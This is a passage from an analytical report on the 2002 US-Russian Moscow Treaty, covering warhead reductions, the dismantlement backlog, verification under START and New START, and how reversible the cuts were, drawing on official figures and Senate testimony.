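The 2005 figure comes from Boese, the 2006 figure from Kile and colleagues, and the figure for the start of 2008 from the Arms Control Association's *START Anew*. The February and May 2009 figures are both from Kristensen (2009), *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*. The last figure comes from a State Department document of April 2010, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels*.

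Every number is lower than the one before, so there is no sign that the United States put warheads back while the Moscow Treaty was in force, though snapshots this far apart cannot rule out a brief increase between two dates. The pace varied, with the total falling by 182 in 2006 and by 825 in 2007. By the end of 2006 the Pentagon had met its own target for fiscal year 2007.

The cuts affected submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. According to Kile and colleagues, by 2005 the Navy had reduced the warheads on each Trident missile from eight to an average of six, and it planned to go down to four. The Air Force was reducing most Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, though about 25 would still carry three. It would keep several hundred more warheads in storage for the other Minuteman missiles. It also retired its advanced cruise missiles and may have withdrawn about 860 older ones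 from the bomber force in 2007.

Some warheads removed from one type of missile were later deployed on another. The Air Force replaced the 170-kiloton W62 on some Minuteman missiles with the 300-kiloton W87, which it took from the Peacekeeper missiles it was retiring. The total number of deployed warheads still fell, but the average Minuteman warhead became more powerful.

### Cuts that Washington ordered by itself

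The treaty did not limit the total stockpile, meaning deployed warheads and reserves together. The United States decided on its own to reduce that too. In 2004 Bush ordered a cut of nearly 50 per cent from the level when he took office, to be complete by 2012. NNSA's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2008) describes the order as coming "in addition to this treaty".

Congress had asked for a revised stockpile plan in the report that accompanied the energy budget for 2004, and Norris and Kristensen (2004), in *What's Behind Bush's Nuclear Cuts?*, credited it with pushing the administration to act. The numbers were secret, but Norris and Kristensen estimated that the order would reduce the stockpile from more than 10,000 warheads to about 6,000.

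On 18 December 2007 the White House announced that the cut would take effect by the end of that year, five years early, and officials added that a further reduction of 15 per cent would follow by 2012. No plant could have taken apart thousands of warheads in the 13 days that remained, but the cut did not require this. Kristensen explained in *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts* that the decision moved ownership of the warheads from the Defense Department to the Energy Department and did not in itself destroy any of them.

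The Energy Department also lacked room for the warheads at Pantex, so most of the "cut" warheads were likely to stay for several years at the military bases where they already were. Kile and colleagues concluded that the reduction had so far taken place "largely on paper", close to the phrase Russia had used in its January 2002 complaint.

That criticism is fair as a description of December 2007. It is less fair to the 2004 order as a whole, because retired warheads were in line for dismantlement and the Energy Department eventually dismantled most of them. Warheads in the responsive force were not in line for dismantlement. However, neither decision bound Bush's successors or gave Russia any right to object if a later president changed course.

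### What the declassified totals show

On 3 May 2010 the Obama administration became the first to publish the current size of the American stockpile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) gave it as 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The earlier secrecy had caused a good deal of confusion. In early 2009 the Associated Press reported that the stockpile was "believed to be about 2,300", a figure close to the number of deployed strategic warheads. *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* (Kristensen, 2009) put the stockpile at about 5,200, less than 2 per cent above the number later declassified.

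The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Studies and Republican Disarmers* gives warhead figures for the start and end of the Bush presidency. Subtracting the deployed strategic warheads from the total leaves a remainder that includes reserves, spares and tactical weapons (shorter-range weapons that the treaty did not cover).

| US warheads | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic | 5,668 | 1,968 | -3,700 |
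| Rest of the stockpile | 4,858 | 3,145 | -1,713 |
| Total stockpile | 10,526 | 5,113 | -5,413 |

Critics of the treaty had expected the warheads to move from the missiles to the reserve. Many did, but the reserve did not grow, because the Defense Department retired more warheads than it took out of deployment. It is harder to say how far the strategic reserve shrank, because tactical weapons may account for much of the fall of 1,713. Bleek counted more than 1,000 tactical weapons in working storage in 2002, plus several hundred in the field, while Kristensen counted about 500 in all in 2009.

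About 5,400 warheads left the stockpile in these years, and most of that number were still matched by whole warheads in the dismantlement queue. Kristensen estimated the queue at 4,200 in February 2009, and the Arms Control Association gave a figure of roughly 4,500 in 2010. Later official numbers allow a check. According to NNSA (2024), about 2,000 retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 2023. Between September 2009 and September 2023 the United States dismantled 3,340 warheads, and the stockpile fell by 1,365, which is roughly the number that newly joined the queue. The queue in September 2009 was therefore about:

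2,000 + 3,340 - 1,365 = 3,975

Adding this to the stockpile gives around 9,100 intact American warheads in late 2009. Of these, 1,968, or a little over a fifth, counted under the Moscow Treaty.

The stockpile kept shrinking after the treaty lapsed, though more slowly. It held 4,804 warheads in September 2013, according to the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). The Federation of American Scientists' *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* gives 4,018 for 2016 and 3,822 for 2017. By September 2023 the stockpile was down to 3,748, only 74 fewer than in 2017.

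The number of US warheads rose in one of those years, by 20 between September 2018 and September 2019. The government did not explain the increase, but the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests production of a new low-yield submarine warhead, the W76-2, as a possible reason.

### The wait for dismantlement

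During the 1990s the United States took apart nearly 1,200 warheads a year. The rate then fell sharply, and Kristensen wrote in 2007 that it was lower under the Bush administration than at any time since Eisenhower's. The NNSA announced that year that dismantlements had risen by 146 per cent. Kile and colleagues calculated from earlier releases that this meant roughly 260 warheads.

By official count, the United States dismantled 8,748 warheads from fiscal year 1994 through September 2009. The total reached 11,683 by September 2020, according to NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), and 12,088 by September 2023. The average pace was about 267 warheads a year from 2009 to 2020 and 135 a year from 2020 to 2023.

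| Fiscal years | US warheads dismantled | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010-2017 | 2,224 | 278 |
| 2018-2020 | 711 | 237 |
| 2021-2023 | 405 | 135 |

Pantex dismantled 69 warheads in the last of these years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* reported that this was the lowest number since 1994. At that rate, dismantling the remaining 2,000 would take 29 years.

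The main cause of the backlog is that Pantex, the plant that dismantles old warheads, also refurbishes the ones that will stay in service. Kile and colleagues wrote in 2008 that refurbishment had priority. The government then expected to clear the existing backlog by 2023. In September 2023, 2,000 warheads were still waiting. The Defense Department had retired more warheads in the meantime, so this number does not prove that the government failed to clear the earlier backlog, but it does show how long a retired warhead can remain whole when no agreement sets a date for its destruction.

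### Russia's removed warheads

Far less is known about Russia, which did not publish how many warheads it had deployed, held in its stockpile, or dismantled. The unclassified American reports also left out Russian warhead levels, though Boese writes that the classified versions included them. Even the classified figures could not have been exact, because Washington was unsure how many warheads Russia deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *START Anew*.

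Outside analysts estimated that most of the Russian arsenal was in storage. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) reported a total of about 15,000 warheads, of which roughly 9,400 were in reserve or awaiting dismantlement. Kile and colleagues estimated about 14,000 for January 2008, with 8,800 in those two groups. Kristensen worked on both estimates, so they are not independent. It is unclear whether the difference of 1,000 between the totals reflects a year of dismantlement or a change of assumptions.

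Neither estimate separates the reserve from the warheads awaiting dismantlement. For the United States, that distinction is the most informative one available, because it separates the warheads the military wanted to keep from those it had given up. Without it, Russia's 8,800 warheads could be mostly in reserve or mostly awaiting dismantlement.

According to the same authors, the United States had about 1,260 warheads in reserve and 5,100 awaiting dismantlement in January 2008, fewer in total than Russia. Russia had objected most strongly to stored warheads, but it was also keeping thousands of them. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia had less capacity to redeploy them because it was eliminating many of its missiles and submarines.

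The American estimates deserve some trust because figures declassified later were close to them. In 2007 Kristensen put the 2001 stockpile at roughly 10,500 warheads, and the true figure was 10,526. His estimates of deployed warheads were less accurate. Kile and colleagues estimated that 3,575 American strategic warheads were in operation in January 2008, about 700 more than the official count, probably because they had no official figure later than 2006. Russia has never released a total for its stockpile, so estimates of it can't be checked in the same way and may be much further off.

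Estimates of Russia's deployed strategic warheads fell from about 3,300 in 2007 to 2,700 in early 2009, and Pifer (2016) gives about 2,600 for the start of 2010. Russia's total under START's counting rules also fell, from 4,384 in July 2006 to 3,897 three years later. Russia therefore probably did not increase its deployed force while the Moscow Treaty applied, though nobody outside the Russian government can show this from a direct count.

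### Deployed warheads under New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from February 2018. It counted the warheads on each missile but counted every deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever the bomber could carry, so its totals are not comparable with the earlier ones. The change in counting method explains at least part of the fall in the American count, from 1,968 to 1,800, and in Russia's, from an estimated 2,600 to a declared 1,537.

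| Date | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| September 2011 | 1,790 | 1,566 |
| March 2020 | 1,373 | 1,326 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 1,474 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | No exchange of data |

The figures for February 2011 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and those for September from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). Defense Daily (2020) and The Moscow Times (2023) reported the later figures.

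Russia's count of deployed warheads began below the limit and was above it seven months later (Kristensen, *New START Data*). The Moscow Times' *Russia Increases Nuclear Warheads While U.S. Decreases Its Arsenal* reported that the Russian count was still rising when the United States had come down to 1,481. This did not break the treaty, because the limit did not yet apply. Russia was cutting its deployed warheads again by the autumn of 2017, when the American total was 1,393 (Kristensen, 2017, *New START Data*).

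Between March 2020 and March 2022, the American count of deployed warheads rose by 142 and the Russian count by 148, and both stayed within the limit. Increases of this size do not necessarily mean that either government had decided to draw on its reserve. An American submarine that returns from overhaul with 20 missiles and four warheads on each adds 80 to the total. Someone who sees only the national total cannot tell whether a submarine returned or extra warheads were loaded on missiles already in service.

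Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and had stopped sending the required notifications by March. In January 2025 the State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. But the department could not certify that Russia had complied. *State Dept*, a news item from the local radio station Z102.3, quotes the department as believing that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads.

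New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limit on the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia. The earlier gap between START and New START was less open-ended, because the Moscow Treaty's deadline still lay ahead and the two governments were negotiating a replacement for START. Outsiders also have a poor baseline for judging whether either country has added warheads since February 2026, because the regular exchange of data had broken down three years earlier.

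## What each side could verify

The Moscow Treaty had no verification rules of its own. Each government judged the other's progress toward 2,200 warheads using its satellites and other intelligence, information the other side volunteered and, until December 2009, the inspections and data exchanges of START I. START gave both countries good information about each other's missiles, bombers and launchers, but only a maximum for the number of warheads on each missile. It did not cover warheads in storage.

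### What a START inspection could show

Under START the two countries exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their deployed weapons, notified each other when they moved weapons or planned to eliminate them, and sent inspectors to bases and elimination sites. These measures worked well for START's own limits. The State Department concluded in 2010 that Russia had stayed within the central limits for the treaty's full 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. Some complaints from each side were unresolved when the treaty expired.

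Inspectors could also examine the front end of a missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than START attributed to its type. According to the Congressional Research Service, US Navy crews put a shield over the reentry vehicles during these visits to hide sensitive design information. On a Trident missile, the shield had eight spaces, one for each warhead that START allowed. Inspectors could see that there was no ninth warhead, but not whether all eight spaces were full.

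Suppose that a Trident missile carries four warheads:

1. The data exchange lists it with eight, the number START attributes to its type.
2. Inspectors choose this missile and see a shield with eight spaces.
3. They correctly conclude that it carries no more than eight warheads and complies with START.
4. They would have reached the same conclusion if it had carried eight warheads, or one.

The uncertainty becomes very large across a whole force. The American projection for the Moscow Treaty included 12 working submarines with 288 missiles and up to 1,152 warheads. A Russian inspector who examined every missile could establish only that they carried no more than 288 × 8 = 2,304 warheads, which exceeds the treaty's limit even without land-based missiles or bombers.

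Inspections that establish only a maximum number of warheads can still confirm that a country is within a limit when the maximum is low enough. If the United States had registered its Trident missiles under START with four warheads each, the same inspections would have shown that the 12 submarines carried at most 1,152. But in 2009 it still listed the missiles on its working submarines with eight each. Russia's START total that year was also well above the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200, so the START data could not confirm that either country had met it.

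The data, however, were more useful to Washington than to Moscow. START's inspectors could confirm that Russia had eliminated missiles and submarines, but not how many warheads the United States had taken off the missiles it kept.

The American definition counted weapons stored at bomber bases, except for a small number of spares. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Powell how many spares Russia could keep at its bases, he replied that the treaty did not address this. Even an inspector with access to the bunkers would therefore have had no agreed way to tell which weapons counted.

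In 2002, Goldblat doubted that START, which dealt with delivery vehicles, would help much in checking a limit on warheads. According to a 2004 press report cited by the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies told the administration that Russia might be able to deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection.

### The measures discussed in 2002

In January 2002 American officials suggested new transparency measures, such as more detailed exchanges of information, visits to particular sites and additional kinds of inspection. The Congressional Research Service describes several forms these could have taken. Each country could have declared how many warheads each type of missile actually carried, and inspectors could have confirmed, as under START, that no missile exceeded the declared number. Inspectors could also have counted the warheads on each missile.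 Or they could have visited storage sites and counted the weapons there, which would have partly addressed Russia's concern about the American reserve.

Bush said in March that verification was "the most important thing", and Russian officials agreed that the treaty needed a verification regime and could draw on START's. But the two governments could not agree which START measures to keep or which new ones to add. Russia apparently wanted a formal system of inspections and data exchanges. The United States preferred a general commitment to cooperate, without fixed numbers and types of inspection at named facilities. With the May summit approaching, they signed the treaty without settling this and agreed to keep talking.

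American officials later gave conflicting accounts of how hard they had pushed for verification. Powell wrote in his prepared statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures". According to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, General Myers testified that "we pushed hard on a verification regime" but that it never materialised. Powell may have been distinguishing formal verification from the looser "transparency" that American officials had proposed in January, though that would not explain why Myers said "verification". Neither man suggested that the United States had made verification a condition of signing.

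Stored warheads seem to have received less attention in the talks than in public. Russian officials had publicly called for eliminating them, but Powell told the committee in written answers that Russia had made no proposals for dismantling warheads. He added that neither side had shown interest in the complex provisions needed to verify dismantlement or a limit on stockpiles. This is the American account, but if it is right, Russia never proposed a way to verify that stored warheads had been eliminated.

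### Powell's case for START and Nunn-Lugar

American law required Powell to report to Congress on whether the treaty could be verified. He concluded that it was "not constructed to be verifiable" in the legal sense, and told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it did not need to be. The United States had decided to make its reductions whatever Russia did, so its security did not depend on detecting a Russian violation. He said that detailed verification belonged to a time when the two countries distrusted each other.

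He also argued that the United States would learn enough without new inspections. START's data exchanges and inspections would continue until 2009 and add to American knowledge of Russia's forces. The United States would also learn more through the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, under which it helped Russia secure and dismantle Soviet-era weapons. It paid for fences, alarms and better accounting at Russian warhead storage sites, and insisted on information and access before it spent the money.

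Kerry asked whether anything in the treaty's arrangements "gets to the warheads in verification". Powell said no, and added that START had not done so either.

Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, Americans sometimes saw places that no treaty gave them a right to visit. Lugar told the hearing that two years earlier Russia had let him and an American general from the programme into a warhead storage vault. They passed four or five security barriers and found the warheads laid out as if in coffins. Each warhead had a written record of when it was built and what maintenance it had received. Lugar could not read the Russian script and relied on a Russian general to explain the records. He learned a good deal about security at that site but could not determine from the visit how many warheads Russia had.

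The programme was also an unreliable source of information. Before starting new projects each year, the administration had to certify that Russia was committed to the goals of arms control, and in 2002 it could not. Powell told the senators that he "did not have enough information to form the basis of a certification". Lugar said the unresolved concerns were about chemical and biological weapons, so this is not direct evidence about warheads. Still, Russia had withheld information even though American help depended on it, and new work had stopped as a result. (Congress later authorised a temporary waiver.)

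Nunn-Lugar did not help Russia check American reductions. Powell answered that the American system was already open because Congress examined the Pentagon's plans and budgets in public. That was true of the broad plans, but the size of the American stockpile was still secret.

Powell's argument that verification was unnecessary is stronger than his argument that START and Nunn-Lugar would provide it. If the United States was safe with 2,200 warheads whatever Russia did, a few hundred undetected Russian warheads made little difference. But the argument depended on relations staying good, and it did not address any Russian worries about American warheads in storage.

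### The commission and the working group

Powell expected further talks to provide the missing information. American officials indicated that the treaty's Bilateral Implementation Commission would work out more transparency and verification measures, but it never did. The Congressional Research Service reports that the commission rarely met, partly because the treaty contained so few rules and definitions that the two sides had little to discuss. START's commission, by contrast, had detailed rules to interpret, and the two governments used it to settle most of their compliance disputes.

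The presidents had also created a Consultative Group for Strategic Security, made up of both countries' foreign and defence ministers. Powell told the senators that the administration would consider bringing up transparency in the group early on. The group met in September 2002, but the ministers reportedly talked about Iraq and Georgia instead of strategic nuclear weapons, according to *The Future of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Relations*, a policy memo from the academic network PONARS Eurasia.

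A separate working group on transparency in offensive weapons did little better. Boese reports that it met only four times in three years because the two sides disagreed about the agenda. By autumn 2006 the governments had disbanded it and replaced it with talks between Robert Joseph, an American undersecretary of state, and Sergei Kislyak, a Russian deputy foreign minister. The talks also covered what should follow START. Meanwhile, the State Department kept predicting "increasing openness" between the two countries in its annual reports.

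### The inspection gap

START and its inspections were due to end three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit applied. Lugar warned Powell in July 2002 that the gap could be a problem. Powell replied that START's expiry was seven years away, and that the countries could extend its provisions or agree on other measures by then.

The Senate required each annual report to cover what the United States had learned from START and whether it planned to extend the inspections. The October 2006 report said the administration had "no formal position, as yet" on an extension. It also called START a source of "additional data" on Russian forces, whereas earlier reports had called the data "important". Boese read this change as playing down the value of the inspections. American intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded two years earlier that extending START to 2012 would make the Moscow Treaty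 easier to verify.

Russia wanted a new treaty with START's level of detail. The Bush administration rejected this and proposed continuing some of START's monitoring activities. The two countries had not reached an agreement when Bush left office in January 2009. The Obama administration opened negotiations on a full replacement but did not finish them before START expired.

START expired on 5 December 2009 and New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). So neither country had a right to inspect the other's strategic forces during the Moscow Treaty's last 14 months. New START allowed inspections to begin only 60 days after it took effect, so the break in inspections lasted about 16 months. Satellites could still observe silos, submarines and bombers, but they couldn't show how many warheads were on a missile.

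The gap in verification seems to have done little harm, since both countries were reducing their forces and negotiating a successor treaty. If those negotiations had failed, the gap would have lasted through the deadline, and each government would have had to take the other's word that it had met the limit.

### How New START counted warheads

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an attributed number. Each country could conduct 18 on-site inspections a year on as little as 32 hours' notice. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The other eight covered weapons that were not deployed and could include checking that a country had converted or eliminated a launcher as it claimed.

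Under these rules, the Trident missile with four warheads would count as four. If inspectors chose to inspect it and found five warheads, they would have evidence that the declaration was wrong.

Inspectors could not examine every missile, so the system worked by making cheating risky. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors check one missile at random in each of ten inspections a year. The chance that they miss the extra warheads every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about 65 per cent in the first year and 88 per cent over two. These figures are only illustrative, because real inspectors would first have to choose a base, and some inspections would go to bombers. But a government seeking a significant advantage this way would have to accept a large risk of being caught.

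New START counted one warhead per bomber. This spared inspectors from deciding which bombs in a bunker were for use and which were spares, but it did not solve the problem of bomber weapons. The treaty also set no limit on stored warheads, so a country could keep thousands, and inspectors had no right to count them.

The inspections needed continued cooperation from both governments. The two agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Russia resisted when the United States asked to resume them in the summer of 2022. Russia cited the pandemic, while the State Department blamed Russian anger over the Western response to the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 the department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance, and the Arms Control Association noted that the department considered the refusal of inspections a violation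 in itself. Powell had expected good relations to make verification unnecessary, but twenty years later relations were bad and the United States had lost its inspections.

### Why stored warheads are harder to check

Missiles and their launchers are relatively easy to count because they are large and often need fixed sites. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, and it can help confirm that a silo no longer exists. Lugar described attending the demolition of an SS-18 silo at Kartaly in Russia, where workers left the debris in place so that satellites could observe it, as START required.

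A warhead is small enough to move by road and store in an ordinary building. Biden recalled opponents of earlier treaties warning that Russia might hide warheads in garages and barns. The design is also secret, so the owner does not want inspectors to look closely at a warhead. A radiation detector can help show that a container holds nuclear material, but a detailed measurement may reveal details of the design.

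An agreement on stored warheads could require inspectors to establish any of three facts, and each needs different evidence.

| What inspectors want to establish | What they need | How a country could deceive them |
|---|---|---|
| A declared warhead is in storage | Access to the site, a test that the object is a real warhead, and seals or cameras between visits | Put a dummy in the container, or remove the warhead between visits |
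| No warheads are hidden elsewhere | A reliable starting total, production and dismantlement records, and access to undeclared sites | Leave some warheads out of the records and the declaration |
| A particular warhead no longer exists | A test that the object is real, and an unbroken watch on it until technicians take it apart | Dismantle a dummy and keep the real warhead |

Checking declared warheads in storage is the easiest of these because inspectors know where to go and what they should find. The checks would show whether a warhead had left its store, but not whether the country had declared all its warheads.

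Ruling out hidden warheads is much harder. Suppose a country has 5,500 warheads and declares 5,000. Inspectors count all 5,000 and then watch the country dismantle 3,000 of them. They record 2,000 left, but the country still has 2,500. Although the inspectors made no mistakes, the 500 undeclared warheads have grown from 9 per cent of the arsenal to 20 per cent. Deep reductions therefore make an accurate starting count more important. Service histories like the ones Lugar saw could help inspectors reconstruct that count, if the owner handed over complete and genuine records.

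Inspectors can confirm that a country has dismantled 3,000 warheads without knowing how many it had to begin with. But they must be confident that each object was a real warhead, and they must track it to the plant where workers take apart its most secret parts. Proving this is far harder than proving that a country has blown up a silo in the open.

If the treaty had required both countries to destroy surplus warheads, inspectors would still have had to monitor those in storage awaiting dismantlement. Powell told Kerry that even if both countries knew the number and location of every warhead, they could dismantle them only slowly and would have stockpiles "for many, many years to come".

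## Whether the reductions were fully reversible

The commonest criticism of the Moscow Treaty was that either country could undo its reductions whenever it liked. Its constraints, Goldblat wrote, "can be easily reversed". Critics in both countries directed this charge mainly at the United States, and their argument depends on four claims:

1. The warheads that the United States took out of service stayed usable.
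2. It kept the missiles and bombers to carry them.
3. It could put the warheads back faster than Russia could respond.
4. No rule forbade it to do so.

If all four are true, the American reductions would last only as long as American governments wanted them to. The Bush administration did not really dispute this. Powell praised the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for cutting the number of warheads ready for use "while preserving America's ability to respond promptly to changing future situations". The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the United States' ability to reverse its cuts was a fault.

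The *Prepared Testimony of Christopher E. Paine* (2002) was the harshest assessment at the Senate hearings. Paine, a nuclear analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, called the treaty "a sham" and objected that it did not require either country to destroy anything. Some supporters of the treaty shared this concern. After the committee approved it in February 2003, the Acronym Institute quoted one supporter as saying that meaningful reduction "can only be achieved by dismantling and destroying these weapons".

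### The warheads that could go back

American planners wanted many of the removed warheads to remain available. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review [Excerpts]* (2002), which leaked from the classified review, describes a responsive force that would let leaders add deployed warheads "in proportion to the severity of an evolving crisis". In February 2003, a month before the Senate approved the treaty, the Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review Implementation Plan* (2003) directed the armed services to keep enough warheads, and enough of the support equipment needed to load them, to be able to add to the deployed force. It also set goals for how quickly they should be able to do so.

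However, the United States did not keep every removed warhead in this condition. By late 2009 it had about 4,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, compared with roughly 3,100 in the stockpile outside the deployed strategic force. A later president could still have reclaimed the retired warheads, but not those that Pantex had already taken apart.

Powell had told the senators that "many will be destroyed", because neither country had an incentive to pay for warheads it did not need. Many were destroyed, although the treaty did not require it.

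He also defended the reserve by noting that earlier treaties had left warheads intact too. His examples included the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, so the stored warheads no longer had the missiles that had carried them.

Powell's argument about production was stronger. He wrote that the United States needed to keep warheads because "unlike Russia" it did not manufacture new ones. Requiring both countries to destroy their reserves would have put the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia could have built replacements while the United States could have made only about ten new plutonium pits a year.

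That is a good reason to keep some warheads, but it does not explain why the treaty didn't limit how many. The reason would also weaken if the United States regained the ability to build warheads, and the 2003 implementation plan already mentioned planning for a modern pit factory.

### Empty spaces on the missiles

The Congressional Research Service's projection of the American force under the Moscow Treaty can be used to estimate how many warheads the United States could have put back on its missiles. The projected force includes 450 Minuteman III missiles, which can carry up to three warheads each, and twelve working submarines with a total of 288 Trident missiles, which can carry up to eight each.

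| Missile | Number | Planned warheads | Most they could hold | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 450 | 450-500 | 450 × 3 = 1,350 | 850-900 |
| Trident | 288 | 1,056-1,152 | 288 × 8 = 2,304 | 1,152-1,248 |
| Total | 738 | 1,506-1,652 | 3,654 | 2,002-2,148 |

Fully loaded, these missiles would hold more than twice as many warheads as planned. This is an upper bound because a missile with a full load cannot fly as far, so the services might not want to fill every space. They would also need enough warheads of the right types and the equipment to mount them.

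START also made it harder to put warheads back on the Minuteman missiles until the treaty expired in December 2009. It counted 1,600 warheads on American land-based missiles, but 400 of those were for the empty Peacekeeper silos, which left 1,200 for 500 Minuteman missiles. Putting three on every Minuteman would have taken 1,500, more than the registered number. The Navy did not have this problem, because START already counted the Trident missiles on its working submarines as carrying eight warheads each.

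The figure of 3,654 does not include bombers. The projection has 77 of them, which fits 56 B-52s with up to 20 cruise missiles each and 21 B-2s with up to 16 bombs each:

56 × 20 + 21 × 16 = 1,456

The missiles could carry 3,654 warheads and the bombers 1,456, though only 500-850 bomber weapons would have counted under the treaty. The total capacity of 5,110 was about 90 per cent of the 5,668 warheads that the United States had deployed in 2001.

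By late 2009, though, the United States no longer had enough warheads to fill all this space. Its stockpile of 5,113 included about 500 tactical weapons, leaving roughly 4,600 strategic warheads. Some of these were in the inactive reserve, and others would not have fitted in the available space. The decision to retire thousands of warheads, which the treaty did not require, limited a possible build-up more than the treaty did.

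The planned START II force would also have had room for many more warheads. It had 500 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each and 336 Trident missiles with five each, for a total of 2,180 warheads. If the services had kept the same front ends on the missiles, they could have loaded three warheads on each Minuteman and eight on each Trident, for a total of 4,188. That is 2,008 more than planned, about the same extra capacity as under the Moscow Treaty.

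The main difference between START II and the Moscow Treaty was legal. START II would have banned a second warhead on any Minuteman, so adding more would have openly violated the treaty. It would also have removed some launchers that the Moscow Treaty let the United States keep, including the Peacekeeper silos. Paine noted that the Air Force planned to keep the missile stages too. Critics who preferred START II were right that its rules were stronger, but they could not fairly blame the Moscow Treaty for most of the empty warhead spaces.

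The Bush administration also objected to the cost of eliminating delivery vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials worried that removing nuclear equipment from the bombers could limit their use in conventional war.

This is persuasive for the bombers and the four converted submarines, which had other uses, but less so for the Minuteman and Trident missiles. A treaty could have reduced the empty space on those missiles without scrapping any of them, for example by requiring new front ends with room for fewer warheads.

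### How quickly the warheads could return

According to the leaked posture review, the Defense Department expected that crews could take extra bombs out of storage for bombers in "days or weeks", but that adding warheads to land-based missiles could take "as long as a year for a squadron in a wing".

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles, so a force of 450 has nine squadrons, split evenly among three wings. If each wing worked on one squadron at a time and each squadron took a full year, the whole force would take three years.

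The same passage gives no upload time for submarines, although they had the most room for more warheads. Crews can load a submarine's missiles only in port, and the Navy planned to keep two bases for its missile submarines, in Georgia and Washington state. Patrols usually last two to three months, so most of the twelve working submarines would probably pass through port within half a year. Each would need 96 more warheads to go from four per missile to eight. A full upload would probably take several months, or longer if the bases could not handle so many warheads at once.

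| US force | Room for more warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 606-956 | Days or weeks |
| Trident submarines | 1,152-1,248 | Probably several months |
| Minuteman missiles | 850-900 | Up to a year per squadron, perhaps three years in all |

On these assumptions, the bombers and submarines alone could have raised the American total from 2,200 to about 4,200 within a year. Filling the Minuteman missiles would have brought it to 5,110 after about three years, if there were enough warheads. By late 2009, there would have been only enough warheads to reach around 4,600.

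The short return time for bombs also makes the American count look rather arbitrary. Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the count represented the warheads available "immediately or within days". A bomb that crews could fetch from a depot in a few days nearly meets that description, but the count excluded it.

### What Russia could do in the same time

Russia could not have matched an American build-up at this speed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia had planned to build up to 30 new SS-27 missiles a year but had managed fewer than ten. The end of START II freed it to put three or four warheads on each new missile instead of one. But even at 30 missiles a year with three warheads each, it would have added only 90 warheads a year and needed about 22 years to match 2,000 additional American ones.

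Russia's quicker option was to keep its old missiles longer. In July 2009 it still had 104 SS-18s that counted as ten warheads each and 120 SS-19s that counted as six each, for a total of 1,760 warheads. Russia could delay retiring these missiles only while they remained fit for service, and it could not bring back any it had scrapped.

Russian critics complained about this difference. Victor Mizin, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, summarises their views in *The Treaty of Moscow*. Some said it would be better to have "no treaty than a bad one". They objected that the United States would store its surplus warheads, while Russia would have to destroy its old systems because it lacked the money and storage sites to keep them in reserve. Other Russians quoted by the Congressional Research Service wrote of an American "redeployment potential".

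They were right about the imbalance, but Russia would not necessarily have been better off without a treaty, because it would still have lost its old missiles and the United States would still have had its reserve.

It is also doubtful that the Russian military wanted both countries to destroy warheads. Mizin wrote that the General Staff suggested it to embarrass the Americans, who were sure to refuse, and perhaps to see their most secret facilities. If Washington had agreed, Americans would have gained access to Russian storage sites, which the Russian military would have hated. This is one analyst's interpretation, but it fits Powell's statement that Russia never proposed a way to verify the elimination of warheads.

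Russia may not have needed to match an American build-up. The Congressional Research Service projected that Russia would have between 1,624 and 2,064 warheads, depending mainly on how many missiles it built and how many warheads it put on each. A force of that size can deter an attack by a larger one, provided enough of it would survive.

Biden was more worried about how Russia would behave if it doubted this. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a weakened Russia could fear an American attack and "keep a nervous finger on the remaining launch buttons". Russia's land-based missiles with several warheads made this more likely, because they were attractive targets that Russia would be tempted to keep ready to launch at very short notice.

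So the American reserve could make a crisis more dangerous even if the United States never used it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics also feared that opponents of arms control in Washington would cite new Russian missiles with several warheads each as a reason to put warheads back on American missiles.

### The reserve as insurance

The Bush administration wanted the reserve partly to replace deployed warheads that developed faults.

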